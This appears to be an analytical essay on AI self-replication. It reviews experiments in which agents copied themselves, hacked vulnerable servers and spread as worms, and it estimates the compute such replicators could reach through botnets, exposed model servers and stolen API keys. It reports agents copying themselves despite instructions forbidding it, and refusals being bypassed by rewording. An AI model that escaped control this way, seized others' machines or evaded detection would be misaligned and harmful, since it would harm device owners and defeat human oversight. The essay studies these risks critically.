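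Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with instructions that forbade using the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in nine of ten trials to two. A Qwen model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off still copied itself in nine. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials, according to their results, although they write that the Claude models all complied. When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. That change is too small to support their claim that a threat to an agent's survival can override its restrictions. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests.

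*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a simpler benchmark, tested eight models on five tasks: copying their code within a folder, starting a new process, keeping a process running after the original had finished, scheduling a program to restart, and copying their code to a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

SOCK's overall score is a poor measure of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last. Raizada and colleagues explain that the score rewards speed and low resource use, and that a very poor result on one or two tasks drags down the total. The containers had one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the models behind these agents, so the benchmark is mainly relevant to harness replicators. For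 them, these five tasks make up most of the technical work of copying.

### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, added a step that none of these agents had to complete: capturing a machine that belonged to someone else. Palisade gave its agents one instruction, to break into a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application and set up a working AI agent there. No human helped after that. An attempt counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

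The open-weight models copied their own weights and harness. Claude and GPT could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model that carried out the attack | Model that it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
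| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore applies only to the first generation of a lineage it starts, and is not a rate of self-replication. Every later generation runs on Qwen, so its success depends on what Qwen can do, and Anthropic couldn't stop it by closing an account.

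Most of the progress was in installing the model, since breaking in was already easy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre GPU, gained control in 28 of 48 runs and transferred its weights in 27 of those, but got the model running in only 16.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within two hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers then stopped it. A longer series of trials with Qwen3.5-122B gave success rates of 9% for the second machine and 6% for the third, excluding refusals. Refusals were frequent, but Palisade argues that they offer little protection because rewording the task often avoided them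 and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove them.

Even a 6% success rate could produce fast growth if targets were plentiful. An agent would need about 17 attempts for each new copy. Palisade says a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take as long, a copy would reproduce every 8 to 17 hours. Palisade also cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would give each copy time to make at least a dozen others. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the group built a public simulator that extrapolates what would happen if agents could spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests.

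The premise is doubtful because the test was much easier than the real world. Each application had one simple flaw, and breaking into it revealed login details for the whole server, which real applications rarely expose in that way. The agent knew the target's address, and the target had a suitable GPU and nothing like the firewalls and intrusion detection that a company might use. Palisade acknowledges all of this but replies that the types of flaw are common in real software, that AI hacking ability is improving independently, and that its main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. It says the bottleneck is probably finding servers with GPUs that are reachable and poorly protected.

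The traffic would also be easy to notice. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes, and the copy then keeps a GPU busy. Palisade answers that large model transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, and that its agents used varied methods, so defenders couldn't rely on one pattern. This is reasonable for AI companies and university clusters but less convincing elsewhere. The ten-day median also covers intrusions of all kinds, many of which put far less load on the machine.

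Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating known techniques than about an AI acting on its own. For the question of niches, who launches the agents matters mainly at the start. A population of agents launched by a criminal faces the same shortage of suitable machines as one that launches itself, although the criminal can keep restarting it.

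Anthropic has since found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic also warned that models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres.

### Living on captured machines for a week

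A weight-based replicator could reach many more machines if only some of its copies had to run the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) that works this way. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. This one used an open-weight model from 2025 to examine each machine and devise an attack for it.

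On a machine with a GPU, the worm was designed to install the language model and use it to make decisions for that copy and others. On a machine without one, such as an ordinary office computer or a connected device, it installed only the harness and sent its requests to a captured GPU. If that GPU became overloaded or disappeared, the requests went to another. A copy without its own GPU thus resembled a harness replicator, with other copies as its model provider. The copies also shared login details they had found and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine.

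Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and set up working copies on 20.4. The longest lineages reached seven generations. The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained, because it could look up published information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

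Individual attacks often failed, usually because the model wrote faulty code. Jack Clark, in his newsletter *Import AI*, puts the chance of completing a full attack at about 37%. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried again. Once it controlled a machine, it set up a copy 88% of the time, but with tools the researchers had written because the model made too many errors alone. Palisade's agents had no such tools, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

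The evidence that the worm can run on the hardware it captures is weaker than the evidence that it can spread. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their parallel experiments, so a shared pool outside the simulated network ran the model for every copy during the seven-day runs. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool didn't inflate the number of machines captured, because the worm was designed to fall back on GPUs it already controlled, but they accept that the pool may have made the spread faster. Their argument holds only if those earlier GPUs remain available. They didn't test whether five captured GPU machines could run the model for some twenty copies for a week, so the claim that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power combines results from one experiment on spreading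 and another on setting up the model.

The network was also unusually easy for the worm to spread through. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or other active defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen login details, isolating infected machines and patching flaws would all still interrupt its spread.

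Guan and colleagues designed the network this way to test the agent's reasoning, and they left out features that would have made the worm harder to find. They say that its conspicuous traffic results from that choice and that a criminal could build a quieter one. They are probably right, but a quieter worm might have to work more slowly and use less of each GPU, which would make it copy itself less often.

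### Rivals, defenders and the need to earn

The worm study comes closest so far to measuring population growth. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, an average of roughly three new machines a day. Growth was fairly steady at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. At a steady three new machines a day, the average copy adds fewer as the population grows, from 0.6 a day when there are five copies to 0.2 when there are fifteen.

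Those figures include no losses, because nobody was removing the copies. If defenders had removed 20% of the copies each day but left the machines vulnerable, and the worm had kept adding three a day, the population would have levelled off at about fifteen. If the defenders had also repaired each machine they cleaned, the worm would have run out of targets, and its last copies would probably have disappeared within a few weeks. Agent Matrix is the only one of these studies in which anything removed copies. An automated process did so by reducing the number of running services, without investigating what the agent was doing.

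The agents had no competitors either. The worm's copies avoided one another's targets, but they never encountered a machine where another intruder was already using the processor or had patched the flaw after breaking in. Criminals are most likely to have already found the real machines that most resemble those in the experiments, which had old, well-known flaws.

Few of the tests required an agent to earn enough to cover its own costs. RepliBench includes some tasks about obtaining money, but they are separate exercises with simulated people and services. Raizada and colleagues left earning money and buying computing power out of SOCK because financial access was too complex to simulate. Other researchers have studied income separately, in trials where an agent runs a small business. A worm on stolen machines doesn't need income, a point Guan and colleagues stress by putting the cost of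 each new infection at zero. That figure covers only the attacker's costs. The machine's owner still pays for the electricity and loses the use of the GPU, and so has a reason to look for the cause.

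## How much computing power is within a replicator's reach?

In the replication experiments, the agent either started with a machine that could run its model or could easily reach one. Outside those experiments, a weight-based replicator has to find such machines itself, and a harness replicator has to find someone else's model to use. Computing power is plentiful, but most of it is in data centres whose owners monitor it, and most poorly secured devices are very weak.

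### Memory and speed

A model's weights have to fit into memory, and their size is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Hobbyists often compress a model's weights from 16 bits each to 4, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 26 billion parameters then takes up 13 gigabytes instead of 52. The machine also needs room for its operating system and for the text the model is working on.

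That rules out most models on cheap devices. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried two small models on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. A compressed model with 1 billion parameters ran well. Its file was 768 megabytes, more than the formula's 500, because such files usually keep some weights at higher precision. The version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes in all, but the computer had only 3 free.

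Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is how much data the processor can read from memory each second. To write one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses for that token, so for a single conversation

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ weights read per token

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could generate at most 258 tokens a second from a 13-gigabyte model when serving one request. A device that reads 10 gigabytes a second would generate fewer than one. An H100 can generate far more in total when it serves many requests together, because it reads the weights once for all of them.

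Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they run faster than other models of their size but need as much memory. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, describes a hobbyist's server that runs Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 3.11 tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes, and reading all of them for every token at that speed would take more bandwidth than an H100 has. Moving nearly half the model into faster memory raised the speed by 41%, as one would expect if memory was the bottleneck.

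Old data-centre hardware does much better. Downing (2026), in *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second*, reports that a $1,042 computer with three second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 100 tokens a second. The table compares these machines with the fifteen television boxes that Anthropic's researchers used in October 2026.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
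|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 GB | One 4 GB home computer | 13 | 1.1 million |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 13 GB | Fifteen Android TV boxes, about $825 | 0.39 | 34,000 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35 billion | 17.5 GB | Three used V100s, $1,042 | 100 | 8.6 million |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Server with very large memory and two gaming GPUs | 3.11 | 270,000 |

Several processors can also share one model. In *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI*, Ferreira (2026) reports that a former cryptocurrency rig with 72 gigabytes of memory across mismatched graphics cards ran a model with 120 billion parameters. Even a slow connection between cards was only 10% busy, because the weights stay on each card and only intermediate results move between them. A replicator could therefore use a much wider range of GPU machines than just the newest servers.

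### Anthropic's household-device study

The TV box example comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens, instead of data-centre GPUs. They argue that nobody could switch off such a population from one central point, and that the replicators could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do.

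*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes running Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, on fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes bought for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, so the model was divided among them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens (some 25,000 words) a day. An agent would have to fit all its planning, commands and corrections within that total. A command of 200 tokens would take more than eight minutes to write.

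A second experiment tested whether a model could get inference (running a trained model to produce output) working on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. This is good evidence that small models can handle installation, the step where many of Palisade's agents failed. But the model itself may not fit on every such device. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 4.5 gigabytes, and one of the TV boxes has less than that.

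In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, inside a firewalled network. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Because there were only five trials, the true rate could be from about 38% to 96%.

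Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. In a test of the setup step alone, small models left notes for later copies, and success rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. A model that completed each of five steps 84% of the time, without retries, would get through all five in 42% of attempts. At 45% per step, it would do so in fewer than 2%. A population that kept such notes might become better at spreading without any change to its model.

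If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, a date they call a rough estimate. They think small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. The general trend is well supported. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which tracked open-weight models over time, also describes them as gaining in both performance and efficiency. But one extrapolated date is weak evidence about whether a small model will do a long task reliably. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, as quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

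### What the critics objected to

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

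Kurtzer is right that the network test involved no real break-in. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. In practice, though, breaking into such devices has not been much of an obstacle. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million of them, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Kurtzer's complaint that the agents were instructed to spread matters less here, because a criminal could give the same instructions.

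A more serious problem is that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. One model ran on household hardware and a larger one showed that it could spread, but no model did both. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in the network test would close part of that gap, but it would still have to get past real logins and run at the speed of a TV box. At eight minutes per command, some connections would time out before the agent replied.

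### How quickly could such a population double?

Zhou and Freeman put the doubling time at days, and Stanciuc reports a day or more for each copy. The speed of the model sets a limit that anyone can calculate. If a copy needs a certain number of devices, and capturing and setting up each one takes a certain number of tokens, then

doubling time in days = devices per copy × tokens per captured device ÷ tokens a copy writes per day

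With the study's TV boxes, a copy needs fifteen devices and runs at about 34,000 tokens a day. The number of tokens needed per device is much less certain, so the table uses three values. It also covers copies that need fewer or more devices but run at the same speed. All the figures assume that a copy does nothing except reproduce, never runs out of targets and is never removed.

| Tokens per captured device | 5 devices per copy | 15 devices per copy | 30 devices per copy |
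|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 days | 0.9 days | 1.8 days |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 4.5 days | 8.9 days |
| 50,000 | 7.4 days | 22 days | 45 days |

For the population to double in three days, a copy that needs fifteen devices could use only about 6,700 tokens on each one, including failed attempts. That is around 5,000 words to find a device, get into it, install part of a model and fix whatever goes wrong. If one attempt takes 3,000 tokens and one in five succeeds, each device takes 15,000 tokens and the population needs almost a week to double.

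Reading also takes time. Saxton's small computer read text almost three times as fast as it wrote. At that ratio, fifteen TV boxes would need two and a half hours to read a 10,000-token error log. Moving the files would cause a smaller delay because the boxes could split the transfer across their fifteen connections. A single connection of 10 megabits a second would take just under three hours to move all 13 gigabytes.

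An agent could save most of these tokens by writing an ordinary program that captures one type of device and reusing it. Off-brand TV boxes are similar enough for this to work well, and doubling times could then fall to hours. But the agents would then be spreading as a conventional worm, and a patch or filter that blocked the program would stop their spread until they slowly found another way in. Having a model on board would mostly help them recover from such setbacks.

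Dividing a model among many devices also makes each copy fragile. Suppose each device has a 2% chance per day of disappearing because its owner unplugs it, resets it or throws it away. The chance that all fifteen are still there after a day is 0.98^15, or 74%, and after three days it is 40%. A replacement is easy to find, but a model with a missing piece can't run, so another copy would have to make the repair. Keeping a spare for every device would solve this, but each copy would then need thirty devices and the doubling time would be twice as long.

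A tiny model on a single device avoids both problems. Saxton's model wrote 1.1 million tokens a day, enough for more than twenty captures at 50,000 tokens each. However, it passed only six of his eight checks, which were much easier than setting up software on a stranger's device. It was told to control three devices and refuse everything else, but it produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. For now, the models that fit comfortably on household devices are not competent enough to replicate, and those that might soon be competent enough run very slowly there.

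### What two million boxes amount to

A network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, according to Stanciuc's account of the research. The TV-box test leads to a similar estimate. Two million boxes make 133,000 groups of fifteen, which together would generate about 52,000 tokens a second. To match that, each of 40 H100s would have to generate 1,300 tokens a second, a plausible rate for a chip that serves many requests at once.

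A company can rent that much computing power. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) gives a price of $13,200 a month for four H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. At $3,300 a chip, 40 would cost about $132,000 a month, or under seven cents for each of the two million boxes.

Ordinary home and office computers fall between the TV boxes and the servers. A gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can run a 26-billion-parameter model by itself at a useful speed. An office laptop could hold a smaller model, or run the harness for a model on another machine, as most machines did in Guan and colleagues' worm. But people sit in front of these computers, so they are more likely than TV box owners to notice a slow machine or a loud fan.

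### Data-centre processors and poorly secured servers

Data-centre chips have far more computing power than Kimwolf's two million devices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Kimwolf's devices would add about one part in 375,000 to that total. Epoch based its estimate on chipmakers' revenues and disclosures, so it measures how much computing power companies have bought, not how much is idle or badly protected.

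A few large companies own most of these chips and are likely to guard them closely, because each one is worth several dollars an hour. A replicator is more likely to reach chips run by universities, small companies and customers who have set up a rented server carelessly.

It is difficult to count the machines a replicator could take. An internet scan shows which programs respond, but usually not whether the machine has a GPU, whether anyone monitors it, or whether it is a decoy set up by a security company. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo reported more than 230,000 internet-facing servers running one popular tool for distributing AI work. If one in a hundred had a usable GPU and no effective protection, a replicator could take about 2,300 machines. The one in a hundred is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

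A population could grow very fast on such machines. According to the website Live in the Future, Palisade's theoretical upper limit was 13,000 replicas within 12 hours. That means doubling about every 53 minutes, which fits the time Palisade gives for one replication. At that rate, replicas would fill 2,300 servers in about ten hours, so the supply of machines would limit the population much sooner than the model's speed would.

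### Processors for rent

Renting avoids the search for unguarded machines, but the agent has to pay. At the price above, one H200 costs about $110 a day, so if each copy of a weight-based replicator had its own chip, each would have to earn that much before covering any other expense. The firm in Downing's article found that its rented chips cost twice as much as its bill for Claude, and that running DeepSeek's model on them was no cheaper than paying DeepSeek's list price. A provider spreads the cost of each chip over many customers, whereas a lone agent pays for its chip even when the chip is idle, such as while a web page loads. A harness replicator that buys its tokens from a provider is therefore likely to have much lower costs.

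Legal demand also takes up a lot of the computing power for rent. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports on a study of Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose miners were running the equivalent of 320,000 gaming GPUs in June 2026, while GPU rental costs had risen by 38%. The count is probably an estimate, since 112 megawatts divided by 320,000 cards is 350 watts, exactly the rated power of an RTX 3090, and someone seems to have calculated one figure from the other. Even if an H100 is worth fifteen such cards, the network had more than 500 times the computing power of two million TV boxes. Its owners were using it for profit, so an agent that wanted those cards would have had to outbid them.

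### Model servers left open

A harness replicator needs only a model that answers its requests. Many people run open-weight models on their own computers with free software such as Ollama, and some accidentally let anyone on the internet use them. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had seen about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of these accounted for most of the sightings. Fewer than 175,000 were available at any one time, since computers came and went and a home computer may have appeared under several addresses.

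The 23,000 lasting hosts could still be more useful to an agent than all the TV boxes. If each generated 20 tokens a second, they would produce 460,000 tokens a second in total, nearly nine times as many as a network of Kimwolf's size. An agent wouldn't have to install a model or transfer gigabytes of weights, and it could switch to another host when one disappeared. But many of these hosts run small models, and an owner can end the free service by changing one setting.

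### Stolen access to commercial models

The best models are available only from their developers and a few cloud companies, which identify a paying customer by an API key, a secret string sent with every request. Anyone with the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Criminals already sell one another stolen keys, malicious models and prompts that get around safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

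One stolen key can replace a lot of hardware. If a hosted model writes 50 tokens a second, a single conversation with it produces as many tokens as about 1,900 TV boxes, and the hosted model is far more capable. A customer's account may also allow many conversations at once. The security firm Sysdig, which named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024, estimated that one victim could face charges of over $46,000 a day. That was the most that could have been charged to the stolen accounts under their limits, not an actual bill.

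Spending at that rate would probably alert the customer, the provider or both. An agent that used $5 a day on a large company's account might last much longer, so a replicator can quietly take only a small part of what it could take at once. The provider may also recognise many copies by the similar instructions they send, and can disable them all by cancelling the key.

Open-weight models make stolen keys less necessary. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. This helps criminals who own good hardware more than it helps a replicator without any, which would have to find a large GPU server, a harder task than finding a key.

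### Large and slow, or fast and watched

Household devices are the most numerous poorly guarded machines, but they are so slow that even millions of them add little computing power. Data-centre GPUs and commercial models are fast, but a replicator can use only a small part of them without paying, and their owners have strong reasons to protect them. Exposed model servers are moderately fast and have careless owners, but there are only tens of thousands of them.

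Small security lapses on fast hardware would therefore give a replicator more computing power than large numbers of slow devices. If intruders held one data-centre chip in every 100,000, they would have the equivalent of 150 H100s, nearly four times the power of a Kimwolf-sized network. A replicator that can use a GPU server has little reason to use TV boxes, except that it would be harder to remove from them.

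The boxes would also have to be worth using for this purpose. At the rental prices above, a group of fifteen replaces about a dollar's worth of computing a month, and anyone who controls them can use them for whatever pays better.

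## Who already occupies hijacked machines, and do they fight over them?

Criminals already control many of the TV boxes, routers and servers that an agent might try to take. They organise them into botnets, networks of hijacked machines under common control. Some operators use botnets to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Others sell residential proxies, which route a customer's traffic through home devices so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Cryptojacking groups mine cryptocurrency on other people's processors, so they prefer servers to TV boxes. An agent that took over one of these machines would have to remove the malware already on it or share the machine with that malware.

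### The current residents

The two most prominent recent botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, both run on cheap household devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* put Aisuru at about 500,000 devices in autumn 2025, twice its size four weeks earlier. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported in January that the security firm Synthient could see more than two million devices infected with Kimwolf. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security, and digital photo frames were also common. Kimwolf's operators made money from the same devices in several ways, including traffic floods, proxy sales and payments for installing apps.

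These counts are uncertain because a household's internet address changes from time to time and people switch their boxes off. The Chinese security firm XLab saw 2.7 million addresses but claimed only that Kimwolf had infected at least 1.8 million devices. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week and suggested the botnet could be much larger than earlier estimates, according to SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks*. But two million devices would also produce 12 million addresses in a week if each one changed address almost every day. Akamai, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together have one to four million devices.

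These figures all predate March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the two botnets. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Many smaller botnets remain. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) reports that the number of servers controlling botnets rose by 24% in the second half of 2025, to more than 21,000. The number of servers is a poor guide to how many machines criminals control, since one server can direct a few dozen devices or a million.

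Cryptojacking is harder to measure from outside than flooding attacks are. The victim of a flood can count the addresses it came from, but a hidden miner mostly affects the machine's owner, who may never notice it.

### How residents keep rivals out

*Worm War* (Hilt, Mercês and colleagues, 2020), a study of home-router botnets, examined the three families of freely available code that criminals used most: Mirai, Kaiten and Qbot. All three had versions that removed competing programs. Another program, Momentum, carried a list of 438 names of processes to shut down, many belonging to well-known rivals.

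A new AI agent wouldn't be on such a list at first, but Mirai also closed the entry point it had used, which kept out unknown rivals as well as known ones. Restarting the device removed Mirai and reopened the entry point, so whoever reached the device first could then take it over.

Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured this contest with 7,500 decoy devices, which received 300 million attempted infections. A flaw in how Mirai generated random numbers let him work out when each attacking device had become infected and how long infections lasted. He followed 39 variants of Mirai on some 200,000 devices and found that control changed hands often, through restarts, reinfection and hostile takeovers. Some operators specialised in the devices common on particular networks, and operators copied passwords from rivals' lists.

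A newcomer can get in even when every machine is occupied, because frequent restarts keep freeing machines. Suppose rival botnets hold 100,000 identical devices and each device restarts once every ten days on average, which frees 10,000 a day. A newcomer with 1,000 devices that searches as fast as everyone else wins 1% of the freed devices, or 100 a day, which replaces the 100 it loses to restarts. If it searches twice as fast, it wins about 198 a day and grows by almost 10% a day. If it searches half as fast, it wins about 50 a day and shrinks by 5% a day.

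An agent running its model on TV boxes would take minutes to write each command, so it would probably be among the slower competitors for machines to hijack. If it used an ordinary program to search for them, it would compete on equal terms with botnets that have searched this way for years.

### How Mirai's heirs divided the devices

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and took over cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed it for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses, and recognised its searches for new devices by an unusual mark in the traffic. The study counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour, to avoid counting a device again whenever its address changed.

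Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling every 76 minutes early on. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. At the end of that month its author published the code, and other criminals began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another.

These groups differed greatly in size. Infected devices have to look up the address of their control server, so the researchers used lookups at one large American internet provider as a rough measure of each group's size. The busiest group reached 61,440 lookups in a day, the original botnet 58,335 and another group 36,378, while no other group reached 10,000. Bursztein, one of the researchers, notes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that there may have been fewer than 33 operators, because some groups attacked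 the same targets. He adds that very few variants grew large enough to take down major websites.

Improving the program didn't guarantee success. One group added new passwords rapidly but ranked only 19th of the 33 groups by lookups, while the researchers saw no similar changes in the busiest group's programs. Operators also attacked one another directly. Mirai floods targeted 47 of 484 addresses used by control servers.

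The total number of infected devices is better evidence of scarcity than the fighting is. Dozens of new botnets started after the code was released, but apart from one brief peak, the total never rose much above 300,000. We would expect this if the operators were dividing a fixed supply of devices, although internet providers were also cleaning up their networks.

The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, when some variants began entering through a system that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. The number doubled because these variants could reach devices that Mirai had not been able to enter. Fighting better over the old devices would not have had that effect. The gain was short-lived. One variant was so badly written that it knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to take them over, according to Bursztein,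 and the company quickly patched them.

By the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 infected devices were left. The decline was concentrated in a few networks, including one Colombian provider where the number fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the providers had acted against the infections. Rivalry between botnets can't explain the decline, because a device that one botnet takes from another is still infected.

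### How many devices were free?

Mirai's early growth suggests that, at its height, roughly 1% or less of the original devices were free at any moment, if devices restarted every ten days. Its doubling time of 76 minutes means that each infected device led to a new infection about every 110 minutes while almost all the vulnerable devices were still available. Once Mirai held nearly all of them, a device freed by a restart would also wait about 110 minutes, on average, before it was infected again, which is less than 1% of ten days. This assumes that infected devices kept searching at the same speed, and Mirai may have slowed down later.

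But Griffioen later measured Mirai and its variants and found that they would have died out if their operators had not kept reinfecting devices from their own servers. In the terms used for plant invasions, repeated arrivals sustained a population that couldn't replace its losses.

This finding is discouraging for an agent that would survive by spreading from one such device to the next. It would need to find devices faster than Mirai did, keep them longer, or run a few reliable servers to do the searching. But the finding doesn't settle whether free devices were scarce. Mirai's variants may have failed to replace their losses because rivals held most of the devices, or because their own programs didn't keep running. Griffioen found that the programs crashed comparatively quickly on routers. If that was the reason, many devices could have been free.

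### When cryptojackers meet

Cryptojacking groups fight over servers in much the same way. In 2019 the security company Intezer described a contest between two of them, Pacha and Rocke, on Linux servers rented from cloud providers. Pacha's program searched for other groups' miners and shut them down. It also blocked the infected server from contacting a list of addresses, including some that Rocke's miners relied on. Rocke's programs removed competing miners too.

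Cryptojackers have an even stronger reason to fight than people who sell denial-of-service attacks. A miner uses all the processor time it can get, so two miners on one server each earn roughly half as much as either would alone. An agent running its model on the same processor would also reduce the miner's income, so the cryptojacker would have the same reason to remove it.

A GPU server might be an exception. Cryptojackers commonly mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to run well on ordinary processors, so they could leave a hijacked server's GPU idle. An agent could then use the GPU, the most valuable part of the machine, without taking much computing power from the miner.

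### Malicious programs as species

Researchers have treated malicious programs as competing species since at least 2008, when *The Ecology of Malware* (Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues) proposed that defenders borrow ecologists' statistical methods. For example, some species reliably occur alongside others. If malware does too, a virus scanner might look for a few "indicator" programs instead of thousands. Similarly, an island's distance from the source of new arrivals affects how fast its species replace one another, so measuring the turnover of malware on computer networks might reveal where new botnets first appear.

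They argued mainly that the author of a malicious program can't predict or control what it will meet on other people's machines. Imitators may release altered copies, an older worm may keep restarting the computers, and someone may write another worm to remove the first. All of this had happened. For example, the Welchia worm attacked the Blaster worm, and Dabber spread through a flaw in Sasser, so one program's success could create an opening for another.

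Crandall and colleagues tested for competition using two years of data from a single decoy site. They treated 1,453 networks, each with room for 65,536 addresses, as habitats. They treated eight kinds of attack, defined by the type of connection used, as species, and counted a species as present in a network if the decoy received that kind of attack from it. If similar species compete, they should occur together less often than chance would produce, and the data showed this pattern. Without competition, the chance of data this extreme was less than one in 10,000. A separate test found no sign that species helped one another, although it had up to an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

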